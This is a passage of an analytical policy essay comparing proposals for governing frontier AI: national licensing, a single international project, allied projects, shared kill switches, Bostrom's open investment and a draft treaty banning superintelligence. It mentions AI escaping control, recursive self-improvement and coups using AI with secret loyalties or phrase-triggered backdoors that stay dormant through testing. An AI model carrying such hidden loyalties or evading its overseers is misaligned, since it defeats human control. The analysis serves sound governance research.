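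The application could fail on security at this point. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five security levels. A company at level three can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the top levels are meant to keep out states. No AI company had reached level three in 2024, so a regulator who insisted on protection from foreign spies would have had to refuse every developer in the world.

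Because the new model would not exist yet, the regulator would probably test the company's current model and a smaller version of the new one, looking for signs that the full training run would produce dangerous abilities. The run would go ahead only if the evidence showed that the risks were low enough.

During training, the regulator checks that the run takes place on the declared hardware, and the data center reports what its chips are doing. Independent evaluators test the model at intervals. The regulator halts any run that the company did not announce.

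Chinese inspectors visit the data center and compare what they find with the usage reports. International auditors examine the Chinese regulator and would presumably ask for a sample of its decisions. How much outsiders can learn without seeing secrets is a separate technical problem. When training ends, the regulator decides whether the company may release the model, and can ask for more tests or safeguards first.

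**Renewal.** Neither proposal fixes a term for the licenses, but the company's license depends on its record, so a breach in this run would endanger the next one. Likewise, if auditors found that China's regulator had let a dangerous run go ahead, the country could lose its certificate, and every Chinese developer, even those that had complied, would lose access to foreign chips and markets. This would give Beijing a strong motive to police its companies, but it might also make the auditors reluctant to report what they found.

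The licensing procedure can miss what rivals fear most, an intelligence recursion in which AI systems design their successors. The licenses depend mainly on the size of a training run, but AI systems could do this work through a long series of experiments, each too small to need a license. A separate rule would have to cover the use of AI in AI research.

### What American law supplies so far

No government runs this procedure today, though three American states have written parts of it into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report an incident, and set fines of up to $1 million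 for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Through these laws, a regulator learns who the developers are and what they promise to do. In Illinois, an auditor can check those promises. But the company still decides whether to train a model, which under a licensing system would be someone else's decision.

Amodei's plan for federal legislation would move part of that decision to the government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports in detail:

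- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers licensed by the government, would have to test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
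- A model much more capable than its predecessors could not help build the next one until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The waiting period comes closest to closing the gap in the licensing procedure, because it applies to AI research and not to the size of a training run. It would slow recursive self-improvement without forbidding it, and testers would have two or three months to find a fault before the model could pass it on to its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own models, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would impose on everyone. The difference may show how far a company will go while its competitors do nothing. According to Stanton, Amodei wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that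 defects could put the public at risk.

How much such a law would restrain anyone depends on its test for blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The November essay words the test more broadly, as an unacceptable risk to the public. Either test might suit a domestic regulator, but neither covers a foreign government's fear that a project will work as planned and give its country a strategic monopoly, which need not injure anyone in that country. Licenses that rivals were meant to respect would also need a test for the risk of such a monopoly.

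In early December, Amodei wrote on X that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor and let states pass stricter ones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). He also conceded that an earlier Anthropic text had gone too far in overriding state law. An international license could likewise set a common minimum and let countries adopt stricter rules.

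The plan does not include an offer to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would combine the domestic rules with export controls on chips, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centers and a crackdown on distillation. An essay from earlier in the fall called for coordination with China on AI safety, but with the export controls in place. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. Under the certification scheme, access to chips was supposed to be the reward for accepting common rules. But Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary for buying chips, not sufficient, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. China could therefore accept inspections and still not receive the chips.

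### The least careful license holder

When several projects are licensed, the overall risk depends most on the least safe one. If five countries each run a project with an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of its AI over some period, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. If one country's regulator is lax and its project's chance is 10 percent instead, the overall risk rises to 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.90, or about 13.5 percent, and most of it comes from that country.

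The figures are invented, and accidents might not be independent, since five projects that passed the same flawed test could fail in the same way. But they illustrate how the comparison depends on the risk of each project. One project with a 1 percent risk is safer than five such projects, but those five are together safer than one project with a 10 percent risk. So licensing can compete with a single project on safety only if certification keeps the weakest regulator close to the standard.

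National AI rules differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover, fifteen of them by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. The study does not rank these designs from weak to strong, so it is not evidence that any of the twenty is lax. But an international body would first have to get them to agree on what a frontier model is.

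Supporters of certification reply that auditors can look at results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, judges countries on 11 defined outcomes, and Trager and colleagues want something similar for AI. They add that a weak regulator can get help, as Kyrgyzstan did after an aviation audit in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its staff. Strong countries can also run their own checks on top of the international ones, as the United States does in aviation. Joint authorization adds another sanction, because the certificate also protects a project from attack, and a country that lost it would again have to worry about sabotage.

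These replies work best for small and middling countries. They are harder to apply to the United States and China, whose regulators would be judging their own national champions. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspectors with an elevator company's, and remarked that a sign saying the owner had done the inspection might be less credible. The other members also couldn't easily expel either country, because losing a key market might unravel the agreement. Aviation regulators can learn from a crash and act on it, but if recursive self-improvement went wrong, there might be nobody able to withdraw the certificate. Britain, for example, stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh in 2015 after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

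### What the leader would give up

The United States leads by perhaps seven to nine months, and it could lose that lead if license holders agreed not to train beyond a certain level until safety tests were good enough. If American developers reached that level first and waited six months, a Chinese developer that had been eight months behind would be only two months behind when the limit was raised. If they waited eight months or longer, the lead would be gone. An American president who signed such an agreement would have to explain what the country got in return.

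Part of the answer is that the lead is worth less than it looks, because under MAIM rivals would use sabotage to stop the leader from turning it into superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states have no strong reason to accept verification until they face such a threat, and that deterrence can push even reluctant states into mutually beneficial agreements. This argument would persuade an American government only if it believed that China was able and willing to attack, and a government that expected its defenses to hold would keep the lead.

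The leader would also gain a say in how carefully its rivals work, which export controls cannot provide. An accident in Shanghai would endanger Americans as much as one in San Francisco. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the international body's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The United States would then help write the rules that Chinese developers had to follow, and American companies could sell to every certified market.

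Another reply is to limit the speed of development instead of its level. If every developer must wait 75 days before a new model can help build the next, both sides lose the same time in each generation, and an eight-month lead stays at eight months. A leader could therefore accept a waiting period much more easily than a ceiling on capability. But the effect depends on how the law measures progress. Amodei's rule would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a law could compare them with either the developer's own last model or the best in the world. In the second case, a Chinese model that was only catching up would not have to wait. The American lead would then shrink by up to two and a half months with each generation and could nearly disappear after three.

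China has the opposite interests. A rule that slowed everyone equally would keep it in second place and open its laboratories to inspection. Beijing would probably ask for chips in exchange, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls meant to deny China those chips.

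## Designs in between, and the view that no project should be authorized yet

Belfield's plan, which starts as licensing and could end close to a single project, also depends on access to chips. Its four institutions are national regulators who approve large training runs, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project of the United States and its allies.

The agency would do for frontier AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear power. It would write common standards, carry out inspections and help spread the benefits. The organization Trager and colleagues proposed would certify countries, while Belfield's would look at individual companies and data centers and might one day send in its own inspectors. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree. Rivals would learn more about what a given project was doing, but they would also get closer to its secrets.

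The chip agreement would give states a reason to meet the agency's standards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met them, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows exports of nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. A state could not get around this for long by stockpiling, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years or even months. Most of the electronics trade would not be affected, since Belfield and several coauthors estimated that such chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

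Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the general hostility, Beijing's objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could harmonize the rules of friendly countries but could not protect their projects from sabotage, because China, the state most able to attack them, would not have signed any agreement. The chip agreement at least offers Beijing a way to regain access to the chips by accepting checks, which the current export controls do not.

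### An allied project that absorbs the others

Belfield models the joint project on the F-35 fighter, which one American company builds with subcontractors from partner countries. Partners are grouped into three tiers by what they pay and what they get in return. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Washington would make the decisions, and allies and companies could comment on them. The allies and companies would get their influence from what they could withhold, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or chips from Taiwan. They would have less power than the founding members of the "Intelsat for AGI" that Forethought published, who would have votes and kill switches.

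The project would begin with a pilot. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model under strict safety tests, and then decide whether to pay for another round. Rounds would come every year or two, so no government would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start. If the rounds went well, the remaining private and national projects would join. Belfield would not ban them, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the allied project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The project would pass its older chips on to licensed companies and agencies in the member countries, which could build smaller models or adapt the project's own. Frontier development would go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

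All four of those projects are Western, so the one that remained would still compete with China's. Under preferential sales, unlike under a legal monopoly, a company with chips one generation old could also still train a very large model by buying more of them and waiting longer. Exclusive sales would prevent this, but Belfield mentions them only as a possibility.

To support the plan, Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. It comes second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These are one person's judgments, and a ranking does not show how far apart the options are. Since all three options are Western, the ranking is also little evidence on whether rival blocs should each have a licensed project.

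Belfield calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, but expects an allied project to frighten Beijing less than a purely American one. An American president who wanted to use advanced AI in a surprise attack would have to bring allies and companies along, which would be hard to do in secret. The partners would also have to share risk assessments and test results with one another, and they could pass edited versions to China. If Washington decides alone, this reassurance seems to me weak protection against MAIM-style sabotage. Allies without a vote could leave the project in protest, but perhaps only after the attack.

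### Shared sites and a minority's off switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAIM, would give other countries the power to stop the work themselves. A new international organization would gather most of the computing power that can train frontier AI into a few closely watched sites, starting with the largest existing data centers and merging them over time. Elsewhere, AI research could not exceed a set amount of computation, and that limit would fall as algorithms improved. The organization would begin with a strong executive, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the early 1950s put the heavy industry of recent enemies under one authority.

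Up to this point, the design is close to the Multinational AGI Consortium, but it differs in how it restrains members and projects. The organization could punish a member in steps, cutting off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power. Harsher steps would need more votes. Members would hold remote off switches for the data centers, and an illustrative 30 percent of them could shut a project down. This threshold would be low enough that a dangerous project's allies could not protect it by declining to act, but high enough that no single state could abuse the switches. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason.

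Whether 30 percent is a sensible threshold depends on who the members are. If only the United States and China belonged, each would be half the membership and could shut down the world's frontier AI alone. If 100 states belonged, 30 small ones could shut it down against the wishes of both, and neither would readily sign such an agreement. Weighting votes by computing power would create the opposite problem, because the United States has so much that it could probably force a shutdown alone.

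Once the situation was stable, states would get back a growing share of the chips, but only to run the organization's models for approved and monitored purposes. Quotas would depend on population and need, and no longer on how many chips a country had bought. Training would stay at the shared sites. The design would therefore give one organization the exclusive right to build, as a sole mandate does, while leaving each state some of the leverage over its rivals that it would have under licensing.

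A host country could seize a site and disconnect the switches. To guard against this, the strategy relies on switches inside the chips and, failing that, on missiles. Belfield includes similar features in the plan for a chip agreement, but puts them in its third phase because engineers still have to develop versions that don't make the chips slow or insecure. Until they do, the 30 percent rule would rest largely on the threat of force that already exists under MAIM.

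### A third project, or a network of them

Belfield treats an allied project without the United States as a fallback. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes such a project the goal. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not David Abecassis, who doubts that rivals could react in time to a recursion.) The blueprint is for "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone.

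These countries can now either buy American or Chinese systems and depend on the seller, or avoid them and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues want them to pool their resources in a few core facilities, fewer than there are members. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people, and each member's rights to the resulting models could depend on how much it put in. Appointed managers would have enough freedom to decide quickly.

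They would have to close a large gap. In October 2025, according to the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, about 7 percent of the American total. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would be a large increase if the chips arrive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and its computing cluster about $20.6 billion, though they acknowledge that other forecasts are much higher.

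They are more hopeful about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count would include a French scientist who has spent 20 years in California, whom the project would have to persuade to move.

The bridge powers would own their project jointly, as the members of a single authorized project would, but they would not stop anyone else from training. Abecassis and colleagues say that the partnership need not dominate the frontier to be useful. On its own, then, the blueprint would add a competitor. It could be more valuable within a licensing agreement, because middle powers with no project have little to gain from a license, and a joint project would make a license worth having. Washington would still have leverage over the project, since the blueprint assumes that the chips will be American.

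Bengio, a co-author of the blueprint who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, had earlier suggested spreading the work among several laboratories. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) described a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded but independent of any government. Their one mission would be to build safe AI that could defend humanity against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to. A multilateral body would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. Its rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

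Like the critics of a monopoly, Bengio worries about concentrated power, and he thinks licensing could lead to it too. If regulators let only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories may become too powerful. Several independent laboratories would dilute that power. If one democracy collapsed or one laboratory produced a rogue AI, the others could resist with systems of about the same strength. To stay level, the laboratories would share their discoveries with one another, but they would withhold many from the public so that bad actors could not design attacks around the new defenses.

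This sharing is also the network's weak point, because laboratories that use the same methods could make the same mistake, and several rogue systems might then appear at once with no good ones to oppose them. Bengio would connect the network to the United Nations and share some safety methods with every country, but its members would be democracies, and China would have to take their word that the most capable AI in the world was only for defense.

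### Selling shares to rivals

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes reassuring other countries by letting them invest in AGI development. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, probably the American one, and people, funds and governments around the world could own shares in those companies. In a later version, he calls the model "basically the status quo", or something the status quo imperfectly approximates, and does not claim high conviction in it.

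Bostrom stays neutral on whether there should be one company or several. Governments could help a single company get far ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to chips, and letting it buy those competitors. If there were several, a company that held back a harmful product would lose sales to another that did not. Bostrom notes that anyone who wants the leading developer to have real influence over how AGI affects the world has a reason to prefer one company, or very few.

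Rival powers could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The hope is that investors in Beijing or Riyadh would lose money if anyone attacked or seized the company, and would press their governments to leave it alone. To make seizure harder, the company could spread its data centers across several countries, and the American government could promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom also mentions a remote switch that would disable critical hardware if enough of its holders agreed, much like the 30 percent rule.

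Shareholders may have little control. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share carries 1,000. Someone who held 1 percent of the stock in founder's shares would outvote the other 99 percent in ordinary shares by about ten to one. Bostrom would ideally spread both kinds widely, but might restrict founder's shares to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government could also block a product or shut down development over shareholders' objections. A Chinese investor would have a claim on the profits, but the Chinese government would have little protection if the American government used the finished AI militarily.

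Bostrom defends the model as fairer than nationalization. He puts worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8 percent of humanity would have none. Bostrom accepts that a truly international project would be more equal than either, but doubts that today's powerful governments and funders would agree to it or that it could move fast enough.

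### A treaty with no authorized project

All of these plans let somebody build the most advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit this until the dangers were under control, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

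They argue against both sole mandates and licensing on the grounds that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make superintelligent AI share human values. A regulator cannot sensibly license a project without a test that separates safe projects from unsafe ones, and having many member states does not give a consortium such a test. They point out that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that governments take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against risks hundreds of times less likely.

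The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23, to prevent anyone from improving today's best systems by training them longer. Companies could still run those systems. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

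A cap on computation would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After five years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21, too few for developers to have to report the run. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative here. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

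The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Either country could therefore block any lasting loosening of the ban, whereas the 30 percent rule would let a minority stop a project already running.

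This arrangement would still allow sabotage. Signatories would promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and possibly escalating to disrupting the project. The threat behind MAIM would thus be used to enforce a common rule, and no project would be promised safety from it.

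Scher and colleagues admit that keeping track of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This is a good reply to people who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to supporters of licensing, who also want to prevent that outcome and would do so without policing what scientists study.

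Timing is a more serious problem for the treaty. The treaty relies mainly on preventing dangerous training, and Scher and colleagues warn that this is no longer enough once someone has built an AI that can automate much of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people run existing models, which is far more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and the treaty takes a few years to negotiate, governments would need a stricter one by the time they signed it.

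### Whether an exempt project would be safer

Even people who want a strict cap sometimes make an exception for one trusted international project, as the Multinational AGI Consortium's founders would. If the reason for the cap is that nobody can build AGI safely, the exception is hard to defend. An AI that escapes its makers' control is just as dangerous if an international body built it as if OpenAI or the US military did. Raising or lowering the cap does not help. If it is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be unsafe, the exempt project should not exceed it either.

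A government can also much more easily explain to its citizens that a line is too dangerous for anyone to cross, even to cure cancer, than that it is too dangerous for them but not for a group that calls itself more responsible.

The argument is strongest against an exempt project that would build AI the same way as everyone else. The consortium's researchers would instead stop whenever they could not prove the next step safe. If such proofs are out of reach, as Scher and colleagues believe, a consortium that kept its rules would train nothing dangerous, and for years it would differ little from a ban combined with a research institute. The two sides would then disagree mostly about who may decide when to end the wait. A consortium with its own chips, staff and budget would have an interest in ending it early.

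Scher and colleagues do leave room for an eventual joint project. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project. National leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

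### A joint project as a condition for lifting limits

Finke examines the last idea more closely, asking whether states that have capped AI training should raise the cap once they have founded a global project. Everyone outside the project would remain under the old limits. Compared with several other conditions, Finke rates this one well on verifiability, since everyone can see whether the project exists. It is only middling as a sign that the danger has passed, because the project would still have to work out when to go further, though it could do so without pressure from close rivals.

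It does badly on sovereignty and precedent. Governments have little reason to want a project that, as Finke warns, could outgrow any one of its founders. States might therefore never found it, and a treaty that waited for it would keep the limits in place long after they had served their purpose. If the treaty also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying away. A leading power content with the freeze would have good reason to do this, and so would a power using the time to catch up.

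Finke's own recommendation leaves the question open at first. The cap would last five years while the new organization worked out the conditions for raising it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest frontier data center so far. The withdrawal clause is there in case a country outside the treaty starts to catch up.

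Five years is much shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind, and a deadline encourages developers to spend the time preparing to race once it passes. But a president who would never give up AGI for a generation might agree to five years. If the organization settled on conditions by then, states could still choose between one project and several, and they would know more about the risks.

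The table compares the designs by how many projects could train the most advanced AI and who could stop them.

| Design | Projects that may train frontier AI | Who may stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | One | The consortium's own overseers |
| Certified national licensing | Several, under national regulators | Each country's regulator; other countries can only withhold trade |
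| Belfield's allied project | About four Western ones at first, perhaps one later, plus China's | National regulators at first, then mainly the US government |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | One international developer at a few shared sites | The organization, or about 30 percent of its members; single states by force |
| Bridge-power partnership of Abecassis and colleagues | All the existing ones, plus one | The partners, for their own project only |
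| Bengio's network | Several independent laboratories, alongside companies under regulation | Each laboratory, within the umbrella body's rules |
| Bostrom's open investment | One company or several | The host government, and perhaps a group of holders of a remote switch |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | None until the signatories lift the ban | Every signatory at home, and signatories together against outsiders |
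| Finke's time-limited cap | None above the cap for at least five years | Every signatory at home, unless it withdraws |

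## Whether a single project would concentrate power too far

Under a sole mandate, one organization would control the most capable AI in the world, and nobody outside it would have an equally strong system with which to resist. Forethought's note on world government describes how much power this could give the project. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what values and rules to train into it, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including the power to change the rules later. The board would then control the first AGI and every system that the AGI went on to build. If progress were fast enough, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage rival attempts at superintelligence. Only the project's own leaders could decide whether to hand power back afterwards.

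Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can manage without outsiders such as chipmakers. MacAskill is also less worried about it than he was. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of his plan, he gives more weight than before to the possibility that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, which has made him more hesitant about an international project. A muted explosion would make a single project less dangerous but also weaken the case for having one.

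### What one Western project would change

The most detailed analysis of the danger is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. It examines a smaller merger, in which one project would replace the several now under way in the West and China would still have its own.

Merging the projects would give one organization the chips, money and researchers now divided among several. It would also leave no rival experts, who are best placed to notice abuse. An engineer at Google can recognize suspicious behavior in an OpenAI model, and Google may win customers if the public hears about it. After a merger, few people outside the project would have the skill to find such behavior, and none would have a commercial reason to expose it. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to prove that its AI serves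 the public as well as its makers.

A single project would also give outsiders less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell their best systems soon and at low prices, whereas a single project could keep its best system for itself. Hadshar and Davidson think losing that access would matter far more than missing the latest chatbot, because future systems may let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale.

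A single project would also move closer to the government. The President's attention is limited, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely the White House can work with each. It would gain access to government resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a good design could lessen all of these problems. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The project could publish more about its capabilities and risks, and the law could forbid it to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. In the strictest version, it would do only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies. But the project would sell its models only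 because of a policy that its leaders could reverse, whereas competition forces companies to sell. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring such checks once it was hugely powerful.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be very sure it would be good. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several.

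Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they have not modeled the trade-off between that risk and dictatorship. A human dictator can only use AI that still obeys humans, so someone who thinks that racing companies would probably lose control could accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about power and still prefer one project.

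### From one bloc to the whole world

A global mandate would remove competitors more completely. In Hadshar and Davidson's scenario, Chinese engineers could still test Western models and publish what they found, but with only one authorized project, no one else would be working at the frontier. In a joint project, distrust among the member governments could partly replace this outside scrutiny. A Japanese engineer on the project, for example, would have the skill to spot an abuse and could report it to a government that wanted to know. This works only if members can place their own people in the most sensitive work, which the Multinational AGI Consortium would allow only a few members to do.

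The loss of access would be almost the same under a global project. No competitor would force it to sell anything, so outsiders would depend on the treaty's promises. Under MacAskill's plan, well-behaved non-members would get cheap access, but only to models the project chose to make available. Deploying a model counts as a major decision, so the United States could block it.

Of the concerns about a single project, the risk that it merges with one government applies least to an international project, provided that no member dominates. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project with an American majority, and an American company would probably do the work, so that risk would apply almost fully.

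Members of an international project can restrain one another, but outsiders would find the coalition harder to restrain than any single country. Forethought's note on world government points out that other countries could check a project run by one government by threatening war, or by withholding parts that chipmakers need, until they got the model weights. A consortium would already include many of those countries and perhaps the whole chip supply chain, so fewer states would remain to make such threats.

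### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar looked at the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed help from many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this protection.

AI could help someone stage a coup through ordinary institutions. A head of government could fill the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty to one person or group into a model, which other institutions would then adopt without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and persuade while everyone else worked with weaker ones.

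A sole mandate makes that last route easier, because one project has exclusive access from the start and need not release a model to keep up with competitors. Licensed companies could also hold models back, but each would lose sales, and its rivals would soon have something similar.

Secret loyalties are hard to find in any model. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes simpler forms that are already feasible, called backdoors, in which a particular phrase triggers malicious behavior. A backdoor can stay dormant throughout testing, and larger models appear to be easier to backdoor than smaller ones. A single project would build the world's largest model and presumably supply it to every member government, so one hidden loyalty could reach all their ministries at once. Governments that bought from several developers could at least compare the models' answers.

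MacAskill's draft treaty limits whom the AI may be loyal to, which would stop a government from openly demanding its obedience. But unless independent experts could examine the finished model, someone could still build in a secret loyalty that the written specification does not mention.

Supporters of an American project sometimes answer that the Constitution already divides power among three branches. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, questions whether that division would hold. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, making a coup far more likely to succeed. Congress and the courts rely on other people to carry out their decisions, and those people might no longer be strong enough to do so.

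### Who would win the votes

In a joint project, the first protection against these risks is the voting rule. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes allocating votes by equity, so the American majority would decide ordinary matters.

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power, which voting researchers measure by how often its vote could change a result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews research showing that the two can differ greatly at the International Monetary Fund, and that the voting system there favors the United States at the expense of all other members. The difference would be larger in the single project, where the United States would have 52 percent of the votes on ordinary decisions but all of the power, because no other country's vote could change the result.

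Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of them, because the other countries have at most 48 percent. MacAskill lists enforcing the treaty as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

Whether the United States could also pass major decisions alone depends on which shares count toward the vote. Companies get no vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent reserved for later buyers and their shares were excluded, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points of equity, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The 10 percent for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. MacAskill's summary bases votes on equity, but his draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

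| Who buys the last 23 percent | Do non-members vote? | Points of equity counted | US share of votes | Points the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the third row, the United States only just exceeds two-thirds of the vote. If non-members can vote, it falls below two-thirds once other countries buy slightly more than one point, but it would then need very little help to make up the difference. For example, if countries held five of the 23 points, it would be 2.7 points short, which two average founders could supply. If non-members cannot vote, countries would have to buy more than 11 points to deny the United States a two-thirds majority of its own.

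The same arithmetic applies on the first day, before the project has sold any of the 23 percent. If unsold shares do not count, the United States starts with at least 67.5 percent. It could then decide alone which company to hire, what values to train into the AI, and whether to amend the treaty. The sale of shares is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority would presumably decide how quickly other countries could buy in.

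The members could prevent this by requiring major decisions to win two-thirds of all equity, including shares that cannot vote. Companies' shares would then count as votes against every major decision. If companies held the whole 23 percent, countries with only 10.4 points between them could block a decision. The other eight founders have 15 points, so together they could block one. This would restrain the United States more firmly, but the project might often be unable to act.

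The stronger safeguard is the rule in MacAskill's summary that six of the nine founders must also agree to major decisions. The United States would then need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision no matter how the shares were divided. The draft treaty omits this rule, so negotiators who copied the treaty would leave out the most reliable limit on American power. Even with the rule, Washington would have a way to win over most of the other founders, because they depend on the United States for their defense.

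The rule also covers only major decisions. MacAskill counts deploying a model as one, but leaves open whether this includes using a model inside the project. A small group that wanted to keep the best AI for itself would use it internally, and an American majority might be able to approve that as routine business.

### Shared kill switches

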